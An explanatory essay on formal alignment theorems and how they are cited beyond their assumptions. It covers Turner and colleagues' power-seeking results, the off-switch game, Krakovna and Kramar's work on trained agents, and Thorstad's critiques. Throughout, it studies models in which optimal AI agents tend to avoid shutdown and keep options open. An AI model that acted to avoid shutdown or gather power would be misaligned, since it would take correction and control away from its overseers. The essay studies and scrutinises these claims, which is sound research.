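# How formal alignment theorems came to be cited beyond their assumptions

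## What does an alignment theorem prove, and when is it over-read?

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that pursue what people want, and that people can correct or stop when they do not. In the mathematical part of the field, researchers describe a simplified machine in a simplified world, sometimes with a simplified person in it, and prove what the machine would do. They might prove whether it would let the person switch it off, or how much harm follows when its goal leaves something out. These theorems apply directly only to the simplified setting, but books, news stories and policy papers have since presented several of them as findings about real AI systems.

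A theorem has the form "if A, then B", where A is the list of assumptions and B is the conclusion. The proof establishes that B follows from A. It doesn't establish A, and if A is false, B may be true or false. Pythagoras's theorem, for instance, concerns right-angled triangles on a flat surface. A gardener can use it to square off a flower bed, but a navigator who uses it across an ocean will get the wrong distance. The theorem is still true, but its assumption of a flat surface fails over that distance. Geometry can't establish that a lawn is flat enough for the theorem to apply, so someone has to check the lawn. The claim that it is flat enough is a bridging premise, an extra, unproved step needed to apply a result about a mathematical model to the real thing.

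### A robot in a small flat

Most alignment theorems concern an agent, meaning anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a chess program or a robot vacuum cleaner. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might start in the hall of a flat and have to turn left or right. If it turns left, it enters a cupboard and switches off for good. If it turns right, it enters a corridor, then goes on to either the kitchen or the living room and stays there.

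Each of these situations is a state. A reward function assigns each state a number, the reward the agent collects for each minute it spends there. Suppose the maker has chosen 3 for the living room, 2 for the kitchen and 1 for the cupboard. (The hall and the corridor have rewards too, but a robot that passes through once and aims at a high long-run average can ignore them.) A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "right in the hall, then into the kitchen". The optimal policy earns the most reward possible in the model. Here it is "right in the hall, then into the living room". The states, actions, rewards and chances of moving from one state to another together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the chosen action, not on how the agent got there.

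If the living-room rug jams the robot one day in ten, and a jammed robot earns nothing, the living room is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 on average, still more than the kitchen's certain 2. Economists call a numerical score for how good an outcome is its utility, and they call the probability-weighted average of these scores expected utility. An expected utility maximiser is an agent whose choices can be described as maximising the average of a single such score, even if nothing inside the agent calculates it.

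We can prove a simple theorem about the flat even without the rug. Suppose the living room, kitchen and cupboard have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, but nobody knows which room has which. There are six possible assignments. In four, the kitchen or living room has the 3, and the optimal policy is to turn right. In the other two, the cupboard has the 3, and the optimal policy is to go straight there and switch off. So if the flat has this layout and the robot follows the policy with the highest long-run average reward, it stays out of the cupboard under most assignments. The proof only involves counting assignments, so it doesn't show that the result applies to a vacuum cleaner in a shop. That depends on whether the machine follows an optimal policy and how its maker chose the rewards.

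### From the model to the world

Five groups of published results raise this problem, covering power-seeking, coherence, the off-switch, proxy rewards and uncontrollability. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in Markov decision processes with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Writers about AI risk have long cited a family of coherence theorems as proof that any agent that is not an expected utility maximiser will follow dominated strategies, which leave it worse off by its own standards than another available strategy would. The forum post *There are no coherence theorems* disputes that any of them proves this. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) worked out when a machine that is unsure of human preferences gains by letting a person switch it off. *Consequences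 of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) found conditions under which maximising an incomplete proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what people want, leaves people worse off without limit. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) used a classic result about the limits of computation to argue that no general procedure can contain a machine far more intelligent than any human.

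Economists met the same gap earlier. *Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) examines Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which pennies and dimes sit on a checkerboard and each coin moves if too few of its neighbours, for example fewer than a third, are of its own kind. Sharply separate blocks of pennies and dimes form, even though a coin can stay where most of its neighbours are of the other kind. Stated with every condition, the result is that if people lived on checkerboards, came in exactly two colours and moved by this rule, then cities would be segregated. "That is not an empirical claim at all: it is a theorem", Sugden remarks. A claim about an actual city has to drop the checkerboard, and that step is inductive, because a deductive conclusion is never stronger than its premises. Getting the same result with hexagons instead of squares, or with a different threshold, supports the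 step but only extends the result to other models. Someone must still argue that real cities resemble the model ones in the respects that matter.

The alignment papers take this step openly. Turner and colleagues write that their results cover only optimal policies in finite MDPs and that they "expect the key conclusions to generalize". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liken their game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, an abstract model of many messier situations, and say they believe their game's core insights carry over. Alfonseca and colleagues state the step as a numbered assumption, that the program of a superintelligent machine must be able to imitate any other program. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that severe misalignment can result if a proxy reward gives even slight credit to something useful only as a means, then presents the step as a question: "Do proxy reward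 functions typically conflate reward and value?" None of the four papers offers a proof of this step.

The premise that connects a theorem to a real system often has two parts, and people who notice one may miss the other. Real systems rarely satisfy the theorem's assumptions exactly, so the premise has to include both that the system comes close to satisfying them and that coming close is good enough. Navigators know how fast the error from assuming a flat earth grows with distance, but alignment theorems seldom come with a comparable estimate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do provide one, calculating how their result weakens as the person in the game makes more mistakes.

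### Five ways a citation goes wrong

To over-read a theorem is to cite it for a claim that it does not prove. The most common way is probably to drop an assumption. For example, someone might write, "Researchers have proved that a machine unsure of what we want will let us switch it off." An accurate version would be, "A machine that aims only at what its user wants, and is unsure what that is, does best to leave the switch working if the user never misjudges when to press it." Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the rational user a "strong assumption". *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) keeps this condition when it restates the result. With a fully rational human, the robot never disables the switch, while with a human of limited rationality, the robot's uncertainty is necessary for it to hold back. A hurried reader could mistake this for a claim that uncertainty is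 sufficient.

A citation can also change the quantifier, which sets how many things a claim covers and of what kind. "Most AIs would do best to avoid shutdown" is an over-reading of "in models with the right structure, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions". The theorem counts reward functions that could be written down, not machines that have been built. If every manufacturer put the 3 on the cupboard, every vacuum cleaner on sale would switch itself off, and the theorem about the flat would still be true. Turner and colleagues note in a footnote that their "most" counts the rearrangements of a reward function equally, though some may be likelier in practice than others.

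Theorems can also be over-read because many technical terms have everyday meanings. Computer scientists call a problem undecidable when no single program answers it correctly in every case. Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no single program can tell, for every possible program and every input, whether running it will harm people. Someone who takes "undecidable" in its ordinary sense may report this as proof that nobody can tell whether an AI is dangerous, but anyone can tell that a program that prints a greeting and stops is harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues grant that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, as they do for train scheduling. They argue that a superintelligence would fall outside those classes, but that argument is not part of the theorem. The term POWER also has an everyday meaning, but Turner and colleagues define it as roughly how well an agent could do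 from a state, averaged over many reward functions.

Another over-reading replaces "tends to" with "will". "An optimal agent will avoid shutdown" should read "for most reward functions the optimal policy avoids shutdown, and for the others it may not". In the flat example, two of the six arrangements of rewards send the robot directly into the cupboard. Even "tends to" can be misread. Turner and colleagues say that optimal policies tend to take an action when that action is optimal for most reward functions, so the tendency belongs to the whole collection of reward functions. A single robot whose fixed rewards are all different always goes the same way.

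Finally, a writer may report the theorem correctly but leave the bridging premise unstated, as in "Pursuing an incomplete goal without limit eventually makes people worse off, so a video site that ranks by watch time will harm its users." A fair version would be "If the site's ranking system pushes watch time without limit, if nobody revises its goal, and if the things users care about trade off as they do in the model, then its users will end up worse off." Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use content recommendation as their worked example, with four things the designer values and a proxy that covers two of them. Total utility rises at first and then falls. But they stipulate the trade-offs in that example, and they also show that a person who updates the proxy at intervals can end up better off. This is the hardest of the five faults to catch. A reader can find the other four by comparing the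 citation with the theorem, but here the two may match word for word, and what is missing is the premise that the site meets the theorem's assumptions.

A citation can omit a theorem's assumptions without over-reading it. The related-work section of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Turner's paper, among others, for analysis of "the potential for advanced AI systems to seek and accumulate power". It doesn't mention MDPs, optimal policies or symmetries, but it claims very little, and a reader who takes "potential" literally will not be far wrong.

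### What idealised models are good for

Every model leaves things out, so pointing out that real machines do not operate in finite MDPs is a poor objection to any of these theorems. Some legitimate uses of a model need only a weak premise linking it to real systems, or none.

A simple model can refute a general claim by supplying a single counterexample, even an imaginary one. Schelling's coins show that sharp segregation need not come from deliberate policy or strongly segregationist tastes. The off-switch game is a counterexample to the claim that any machine which maximises expected utility has a reason to disable its switch. Turner and colleagues could also answer some critics who had attributed the fear of power-seeking AI to people projecting human drives onto machines. Their model contains no human drives, yet most reward functions in it still favour keeping options open.

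A related use is to show that something is possible. Sugden points out that authors who have proved "this could happen in some consistent model" sometimes want readers to conclude "this might well be what is happening around us", which is a stronger claim.

Models also make informal arguments precise, which is the strongest case for using them. In *Not Just a Theory*, the evolutionary biologists Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues (2014) argue that a mathematical model tests whether the conclusion of a verbal argument follows from its premises. Their best example concerns altruism. William Hamilton had proposed that indiscriminate helping can evolve if animals mostly meet their kin, and that animals that stay near their birthplace would mostly meet kin. For years biologists assumed that staying put was enough for such helping to evolve. A simple model by Taylor showed that it is not, because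 relatives who live side by side also compete with each other, and in the model this competition exactly cancels the benefit of helping. No field study was needed to find this gap in the argument. Informal arguments about AI, which move from "intelligent" to "goal-directed" to "dangerous" in a few sentences, are at least as likely to contain one.

Servedio and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of assumption, which helps in judging which unrealistic ones matter. Critical assumptions are integral to the hypothesis, so the exercise loses its meaning if they are false of the world. Exploratory assumptions are worth varying to see what changes. Logistical assumptions keep the mathematics manageable, and are harmless as long as relaxing them would not qualitatively change the result. The finite number of states in the power-seeking theorems looks logistical. The assumption that the person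 in the off-switch game is rational looks critical, since the robot defers because the person's decision carries information. Optimality is harder to classify. It may be logistical if trained systems fall only a little short of optimal policies, but it is critical if training produces something that does not pursue reward at all.

Scholars disagree about how strict to be about this. Paul Pfleiderer, a finance scholar at Stanford, calls a model a chameleon when people apply its conclusions to the economy even though its assumptions have a dubious connection to the world. *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) quotes a passage in which the process begins innocently, with a "bookshelf" model whose assumptions are not unrealistic enough to dismiss out of hand. Pfleiderer wants models to pass a "reality filter" before anyone bases policy on them. A reply, *Chameleon models in economics*,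 recommends rejecting nothing in advance and testing models against data wherever possible.

Alignment researchers have often had no data to test against. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) defends theory on the ground that generally capable systems did not yet exist, so nobody could run the experiment. This defence has weakened because researchers can now check some bridging premises directly on more capable systems, but it still holds for machines far more capable than today's.

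None of this excuses a citation that misstates a theorem's conclusion. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* objected that one might as well say there are no voting impossibility theorems, since people can dispute the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's theorem too. The commenter was right that a theorem with contestable assumptions is still a theorem. But the post's author replied that the complaint was that people had used "coherence theorem" for the claim that agents who do not maximise expected utility are liable to follow dominated strategies, when none of the theorems they cited states this.

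## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

A machine with almost any job has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't do the job once it is off. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued similarly that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, whatever they were built to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in 2012. He argued that some means help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. This idea is called instrumental convergence, and power is the means that worries people most.

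Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares made an early attempt to formalize the idea mathematically in 2015. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes their model as a universe divided into regions. An agent has preferences about each region, adds up its utility across all of them, and moves resources around over a fixed number of steps. The agent doesn't mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and strictly prefers to drain one if the resources would yield more elsewhere. This threatens anyone living in a region the agent doesn't care about. But the model assumes from the start that there are resources and rules for how they move and multiply. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that results with such specific assumptions give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations.

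Turner and colleagues did without resources. Their model has only states, actions and rewards, and they had to define power in those terms.

### Power as an average

Turner introduces the definition with a small game. An agent chooses between candy, a chocolate bar and hugging a friend, and then keeps that choice forever. The reward for each is a random number between 0 and 1, independent of the others, with every value equally likely. An agent with only one end state open to it has an expected reward of 1/2. With two, it takes the better of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With three, the average is 3/4, and with n, it is n/(n + 1). The more options the agent has, the higher its expected reward before the rewards are drawn.

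POWER is this average, adjusted so that it works in any finite Markov decision process:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E(V(s, γ) − R(s))

Here, s is the agent's current state. The discount rate γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.5, a reward one step away counts half as much as a reward now, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. R is a reward function, and R(s) is the reward it gives in s. V(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward any policy can collect under R, starting from s. E is the average over the reward functions being considered, each weighted by its probability. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward whatever it does next. The total grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the factor in front rescales it to a reward per step.

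In the three-way game, let m be the largest of the three rewards. The agent collects m at every step from the next one on, for a total of γm + γ²m + γ³m + … = γm / (1 − γ). Multiplying this by the factor (1 − γ) / γ in the definition of POWER leaves m, so the POWER of the starting state is the average of m, which is 3/4.

If we add a waiting room to the game, the agent starts by either taking the candy or waiting, and it can reach the chocolate or the hug only by waiting. (The robot's flat, with its cupboard, corridor and two rooms, has the same layout.) The candy state has a POWER of 1/2 and the waiting room has 2/3, so waiting is the POWER-seeking action. If the agent cares only about the next step, waiting is optimal half the time, because its reward is as likely to be larger than the candy's as smaller. If the agent cares almost entirely about the long run, waiting is optimal two times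 in three, by the same count as in the flat. With uniform rewards, the exact share is 1/2 + γ/6, which rises steadily from 1/2 to 2/3 as γ goes from 0 to 1.

Seeking POWER can be less likely to be optimal than not seeking it, as Turner and colleagues showed with an example in an early version of the paper. The agent can go up to a state where it stays for good, or it can go right, pass through two more states, and then choose between two final ones. Going right seeks POWER because it keeps a choice open. But they set the discount rate at 0.12, so the distant choice counts for almost nothing, and they made high rewards more common than low ones (the chance of a reward below x is x²). They report that going up is then optimal for about 91% of reward functions.

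That figure looks like a slip, although the counterexample works. Going right earns a weighted average of rewards, with 88% of the weight on the next state, about 10.6% on the one after, and 1.4% on the better of the final two. Going up is optimal when a single reward exceeds that average. If the average is y, this happens with probability 1 − y², and y² averages about 0.49 here, so going up is optimal about 51% of the time. With these skewed rewards, no discount rate could bring the share above 5/9, but 51% is enough to refute the claim that the choice with more options is always more likely to be optimal. When high rewards are common, a single draw usually exceeds its mean, while an average of several draws stays closer to it.

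Even an agent that cares only about the long run can have reason to choose a state with less POWER. In the published paper, Turner and colleagues give an example with two roads, one leading to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3. Every end state reachable from the weaker state is also reachable from the stronger one. Yet the road to the weaker state is optimal with probability 2/3, because the other road is a detour for most reward functions. POWER measures how well an agent does on average, while the probability that an action is optimal depends on how often it comes out ahead, so any link between the two needs a proof.

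### What "most" means, and the symmetry it needs

The answer can depend on the distribution from which rewards are drawn, so the published theorems don't assume a particular one. They use rearrangements of a reward function's values among the states. Turner and colleagues say that an inequality holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of the possible rearrangements strictly satisfy it as strictly reverse it. "Most" can therefore mean exactly half of the rearrangements that aren't ties. Under extra conditions in the theorems, the reverse inequality doesn't also hold for most reward functions, but even then "most" doesn't have to mean nearly all.

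The proof is a matching argument. Suppose the agent in the waiting game cares only about the long run, and candy has the highest card. If candy and chocolate swap cards, waiting becomes the best choice. This swap matches every deal that favours candy with one that favours waiting, and no two deals get the same match, so deals favouring candy can't make up more than half of all deals.

The matching works only if the environment has the right symmetry. There must be a way to relabel the states, by swapping them in pairs, so that everything the agent could do by taking one action has a copy among the things it could do by taking the other. Turner and colleagues prove two main versions of the result, which differ in how much has to match.

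The options theorem holds at every discount rate, but whole journeys have to match, including the rewards collected along the way. Also, the agent must have no other way into the two regions it is choosing between. These conditions are strict enough that the waiting game fails them. Candy pays from the first step, the chocolate comes only after a wait, and no relabelling turns one schedule into the other. (With uniform rewards waiting still comes out ahead, but the options theorem isn't why.)

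The long-run theorem covers agents that maximise average reward over an endless future, and it compares only where they end up. The shutdown result comes from this version. These models treat shutdown as a single state the agent can't leave. If the agent can also settle in some other state for good, ending up outside shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, keeping the maze and the ghosts but dropping the usual score. When going left would run Pac-Man into a ghost, he could reach thousands of other long-run outcomes by going elsewhere, so not going left is optimal for most reward functions. They note that the result doesn't cover states the agent only passes through. For example, a robot that follows such a policy tends not to idle for ever in one particular spot in the middle of a room, but it may well roll across that spot.

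Both versions apply only to optimal policies in finite models. They also assume that rewards depend only on the state and that the agent always knows which state it is in (full observability).

### Random transitions, cycles and reversible actions

After the paper appeared, readers on alignment research forums tried to work out which environments have the symmetry. One of them argued that the theorems generally don't apply when actions have random results. Suppose that an agent in the waiting room who asks for chocolate gets it 99% of the time and a hug the other 1%, with the odds reversed for an agent who asks for a hug. Both requests now lead to lotteries, while candy is still a certainty. Relabelling the states can't turn a certainty into a lottery, so the matching argument doesn't apply.

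Turner answered that environments which almost have the symmetry should almost obey the theorems. He sketched an argument, but did not prove, that under uniform rewards the chance that an action is optimal should change only slightly when the transitions change slightly. This holds in the waiting game, where the 1% error lowers the share of reward functions that favour waiting from 66.7% to 66.3% for an agent that cares about the long run. Turner's answer is right about the average over uniform rewards, but the published theorems make a claim about every set of cards, and that claim can fail. With rewards of 1, 0.999 and 0, for example, the error makes candy optimal in four deals out of six, because a certain 0.999 beats a 99% chance of 1.

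Cycles and reversible actions cause a different problem. An agent loses no options by taking an action it can undo, so when the future matters enough, seeking POWER favours reversible actions over irreversible ones. The forum critic's example was a car on a one-way street with five places where it can park for good, the last of which represents shutdown. The car has the most POWER while it is at the first place, since all five are still open to it. But the first place is best for only one reward function in five, so for most reward functions it is optimal to drive on and give up options. The same critic noted that a move leading to more end states need not be favoured if those end states can also be reached in other ways.

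Turner accepted that agents don't hoard options forever, and compared them to consumers, who earn money to spend it. He illustrated the point about alternative routes with a traveler who has to get to a random place on Earth. The traveler should usually start by driving to the airport, unless they own a jet that can take off from the driveway. The theorems hold in every finite Markov decision process that meets the stated conditions, and the paper has a section on how to look for those conditions. The clearest case is a fork where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

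The critic, who did not dispute that the theorems are true, complained that a reader has to work through about twenty definitions, each building on the last, to find out which environments they cover, and that the informal summaries made them sound broader than they are. This seems fair, because the options theorem and the shutdown result have different conditions, and a reader who remembers only that optimal policies tend to seek power has forgotten both sets.

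### Doing without the optimal policy

The assumption that agents follow optimal policies most needed relaxing, because real systems rarely do. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli found that the matching argument depends on whether changing a setting redirects the agent's choice from one set of outcomes to another, not on whether the agent's policy is optimal.

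Suppose Pac-Man can die, get a cherry or get an apple, and that a setting assigns a utility to each outcome. A maximiser dies whenever death has the highest utility. Swapping death's utility with the cherry's or the apple's gives a setting in which it survives. Each fatal setting therefore yields two settings in which Pac-Man survives, and no two fatal settings yield the same one, so at least twice as many settings lead to survival as to death. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if swaps like these always redirect it. If there are n such swaps, and they all give distinct settings, then at least n times as many rearrangements of a setting lead to the second set as to the first. This result also settled a question left open in 2021, whether more symmetry makes the tendency stronger.

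Many procedures pass this test, though one that picks death under every setting fails. An agent passes if it chooses an outcome at random, or if it picks at random among outcomes that are good enough. Even an agent that always picks the worst outcome passes, because death is the worst of the three in only a third of cases.

Because the theorem is so general, anyone applying it to a system must first show that the system is retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli use the example of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must get past traps to collect treasure. DQN, a learning algorithm published in 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room whatever rewards it is given, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores well and is probably retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli expect more impressive algorithms to be more retargetable in general, which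 would make the tendency grow with capability, but this is a conjecture and not part of the theorem.

It also matters what the procedure is retargetable over. Suppose the player starts the game with five possible moves, four of them fatal. A procedure that is retargetable over moves will tend to pick a fatal one. Only retargetability over final outcomes favours survival. Turner and Tadepalli list this case among those where their results are "not concerning or not applicable", alongside AI that shares human interests and AI that isn't retargetable at all. Turner has elsewhere given imitation learning, where a system copies demonstrations, as an example of a method that changing the utility function doesn't redirect.

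So the sequel drops the assumption of an optimal policy. Its central theorem doesn't need a finite environment either, though the two researchers couldn't see how to apply it to infinite environments that the agent only partly observes. The theorem still counts every rearrangement of the settings equally. The larger set of outcomes must still be the one that requires power, and the swaps must stay within the settings under consideration. For trained real-world systems, the paper offers explicit speculation that different rewards would give a capable agent different internal goals.

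### Goals that come from training

Developers don't pick reward functions at random, and a trained system may not learn to pursue the reward it was trained on. Turner later called it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying a system's goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to extend the theory to account for training.

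The theorems start from the goals, expressed as reward functions, that are compatible with an agent's training. A reward function is compatible if the agent's behaviour in the states it visited during training was optimal under that function. It can assign any rewards to the unvisited states, so swapping those rewards around never contradicts training. The agent then reaches a new state where it can shut down. It would receive the reward for shutdown only once, but it would receive the reward for a repeatable state each time it returned there. If shutdown is optimal under some compatible reward function, and future rewards count for enough, swapping the shutdown reward with that of a repeatable state makes it optimal to avoid shutdown. With n repeatable states in reach, and leaving ties aside, avoiding shutdown is therefore optimal under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible reward functions,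 or at least 90% when n is nine.

Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal, and that training picks this goal at random from those compatible with training. They also assume that states and actions are finite, rewards are never negative, the discount rate is high, and no state from training can be reached from the new state. Some of these assumptions matter more than they may seem to. If rewards could be negative, for instance, an agent facing only bad states might shut down to escape them.

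The assumption that training picks a goal at random turns a count of goals into a probability, and it is the hardest assumption to believe. Krakovna and Kramar's own example suggests why. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Training had failed, and the goal of running to the end fit everything the agent had seen. But that goal is simple and closely related to the one the designers had in mind, unlike a random draw from all the goals that fit. If learned goals usually go wrong like this, we can't learn much about which goal a system will have by counting every compatible goal equally.

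### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most detailed case that these theorems don't support fears of catastrophe. Those fears depend on a strong premise, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The premise is that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain things so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Showing that power would be useful to these agents doesn't establish this, just as a person can find money useful without being willing to rob a bank for it. Thorstad's 2024 paper raises five challenges, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) develops two of them and adds another.

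The most straightforward challenge is premise shifting: the theorems prove something other than the premise that the argument needs. The 2021 paper bears this out. Its proofs concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. The claim that optimal policies tend to gather resources at other agents' expense is explicitly a conjecture, and Turner and colleagues say that they don't yet formally understand when POWER-seeking disempowers anyone else. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad adds that shutdown avoidance comes in at a later stage of the argument. It helps to explain why people couldn't stop a machine that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the machine would try. (That paper also credits the options theorem with showing that most reward functions prefer a room to shutdown at any discount rate. The journeys don't match, so it takes the long-run theorem to get there. Nothing in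 Thorstad's criticism depends on this.)

The best reply is that a result about one stage of an argument can still matter. If a machine has bad goals for any reason, including human error, it makes a difference whether people can rely on its off switch. Tarsney also recovers some of what Thorstad finds missing. He models decisions as trees, allows any assignment of utilities to final outcomes, and concludes that there is at least an element of truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal. But ranking an agent's options by power often requires knowing something about its goals, so the claim may predict little. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. The result therefore supports the fear mainly for such agents, and it still assumes that the agent maximises expected utility.

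Thorstad's "wise fool" challenge is weaker. He objects that the theorems use simple reinforcement learning, a badly incomplete account even of human thinking, to describe an agent clever enough to defeat humanity. But a Markov decision process describes the problem an agent faces and leaves open how the agent solves it. The optimal route through Pac-Man's maze is the same whether an agent finds it by trial and error or by careful planning. The 2022 theorem also covers procedures that involve no reinforcement learning. The objection does have some force against the 2021 model's treatment of rewards, which attach to states and add up over time. An agent that cares about keeping a promise, for example, doesn't fit the model unless the state records that it made one.

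Thorstad also objects that the theorems deal with amoral agents. Even current systems reproduce many human moral judgements, so we can't just assume that a superintelligent machine wouldn't see that disempowering humanity is wrong. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, and gave the right moral reasons. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence of what an agent would do, though, and knowing that something is wrong is different from being moved by it, as Thorstad recognises. The theorems don't strictly assume amorality, since they allow a reward function with a huge penalty for harming people. But the theorems' count also includes all rearrangements of that function, most of which put the penalty somewhere else.

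I take Thorstad's central complaint to be that the theorems describe what would happen if nobody used any judgement in choosing a reward function, whereas we want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make. Turner and colleagues concede the point in part. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and add only that this may be hard. Thorstad takes the point further in the 2026 paper with the example of someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. We can swap the two values, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have turned out to prefer robbing her. The inference is no stronger if we add blackmail and murder to the options, even though most rearrangements of the values then favour a crime.

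Turner has replied with an analogy. Suppose you had good reason to think that typing random strings would usually make your computer blow up. You wouldn't type your thesis just because a thesis isn't random. You'd first want to know what causes the explosions. That is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't give a probability. A better reply would show that real training makes the rearrangements realistic possibilities. Krakovna and Kramar offer an argument of this kind for states that training never visits, but it assumes a random pick. Researchers could test retargetability by swapping rewards in training and seeing whether the behaviour follows. Even a positive result, though, would show only what a developer would get by choosing the swapped rewards. It wouldn't show that any developer would choose them, and Thorstad is right on that point.

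The remaining challenge, threat durability, is whether the danger would survive an easy technical fix. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. A similar change works in the robot's flat. If the cupboard has a dial with a thousand positions, and the robot, once inside, chooses one and stays there for good, there are a thousand end states in the cupboard and two outside it. By the same reasoning that showed shutdown to be optimal for few reward functions, a robot that cares about the long run should enter the cupboard for most reward functions, or 1,000 in every 1,002 if all the rewards differ.

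Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If most agents would go into Dreamland, then the problem has an easy solution. If they would treat all its states as one because the states are so similar, then counting states was never a good guide to what agents do. The defender should probably choose the second option. A cleaning robot's goals plausibly depend on the floors and not on a dial in the cupboard, so the dial positions shouldn't count as separate outcomes. This restores the presumption against shutdown, but only by using information about the robot's goals. The theorems were attractive because they seemed to need no such information. Whoever builds the model also chooses how many states stand for "off" and how many for "on", and the conclusion can change with that choice.

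Turner and colleagues prove a result about shutdown for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward. It applies to any finite, fully observable Markov decision process in which the agent can be sure of reaching and staying in a shutdown state, and can be sure of reaching and staying in some other state instead. For every reward function on the states, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards rule out ending in shutdown as require it.

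## How did the author's own account of the power-seeking theorems change?

Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, announced the research in December 2019 in a forum post titled "Seeking Power is Provably Instrumentally Convergent in MDPs". The title mentioned only one of the handful of conditions needed to state the shutdown theorem correctly. Over the next five years he changed "provably" to "often", defended the work against a persistent critic, and then warned readers not to rely on it, though he never withdrew a proof.

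### From "provably" to "often"

The first correction came within weeks. On 20 December, in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner, posting on the forum as TurnTrout (2019), credited two other alignment researchers, Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, with noticing a problem in how he had interpreted the paper's last theorem. Shah suggested an example. Suppose college leads to either of two careers and trade school leads to a third, but a trade-school graduate can still go to college afterwards. Trade school keeps all three careers open, so it gives a student more power than college does. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one, two students in three should go straight to college. In the published paper's example of two roads, the road to the less powerful state is likewise usually the better one.

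This ruled out the theorem Turner had wanted to prove, that agents seek the future states with the most power. The theorem he did prove was also less informative than it looked. It divides a state's POWER among the outcomes the agent could choose. Shah explained that if one set of outcomes contributes 2K times as much POWER as another, the first set must be at least K times as likely to contain the best outcome.

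Suppose the rewards for the three careers are random numbers between 0 and 1. The highest of the three averages 3/4, and each career is the best a third of the time, so each contributes 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. The two college careers together contribute 1/2, twice as much as the trade school career. So K is 1, and the theorem guarantees only that college is at least as likely as trade school to be the right choice. Worse, we had to know that each career is best a third of the time before we could calculate the contributions. TurnTrout called the relationship "a bit tautological".

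He promised to soften the post's language and added that he knew of no error in the proofs. He thought that if no one ever proved a general theorem, the main drawback would be having to sound "a little less aggressive" when presenting the work to other AI researchers.

About a year later, after several hundred hours of work extending the results and rewriting the paper, Turner rewrote the post too. In the title, "provably" became "often", and "instrumentally convergent" became "robustly instrumental" for a while because a colleague, Andrew Critch, had asked what exactly was converging. The older term later came back, and the post is now called *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*.

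The rewritten post lists several limits of the results. They assume, for example, that the agent can see the whole world, and they don't prove that seeking POWER harms anyone else. Turner also notes that learned policies are rarely optimal. But elsewhere in the post he writes that staying switched on is convergently instrumental in every MDP that has a shutdown state and represents "a real-world task". This claim is a bridging premise and not part of the theorem, because the mathematics doesn't establish which MDPs represent real-world tasks, or whether those MDPs have one shutdown state or many.

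John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, reviewed the post and called it excellent, partly because it proves instrumental convergence to be "highly probable under a wide range of conditions". That summary leaves out optimal policies. His criticisms were more careful. An MDP treats the whole world as a single object, which makes it hard to express that two agents are competing for the same resource, or that an agent controls only one part of the world. Wentworth wanted a theory that explained why, in a strategy game, a few resource counts determine what anyone can do in the long run.

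Turner replied, "You're right." He compared his theorems to results in algebra that reveal the structure of an object once you know its size. With his theorems, you can infer a good deal about an environment once you know how its states connect, but nobody knows how they connect in the real world.

### What changed in the paper

The first version of the paper, also from December 2019, was titled *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*. Turner and colleagues later dropped "farsighted", which had at least indicated that the result was about agents who care about the distant future.

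By the sixth version, the conclusion stated that the results suggest that "in general, reward functions are best optimized by seeking power". It also cautioned that learned policies are rarely optimal, so the results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

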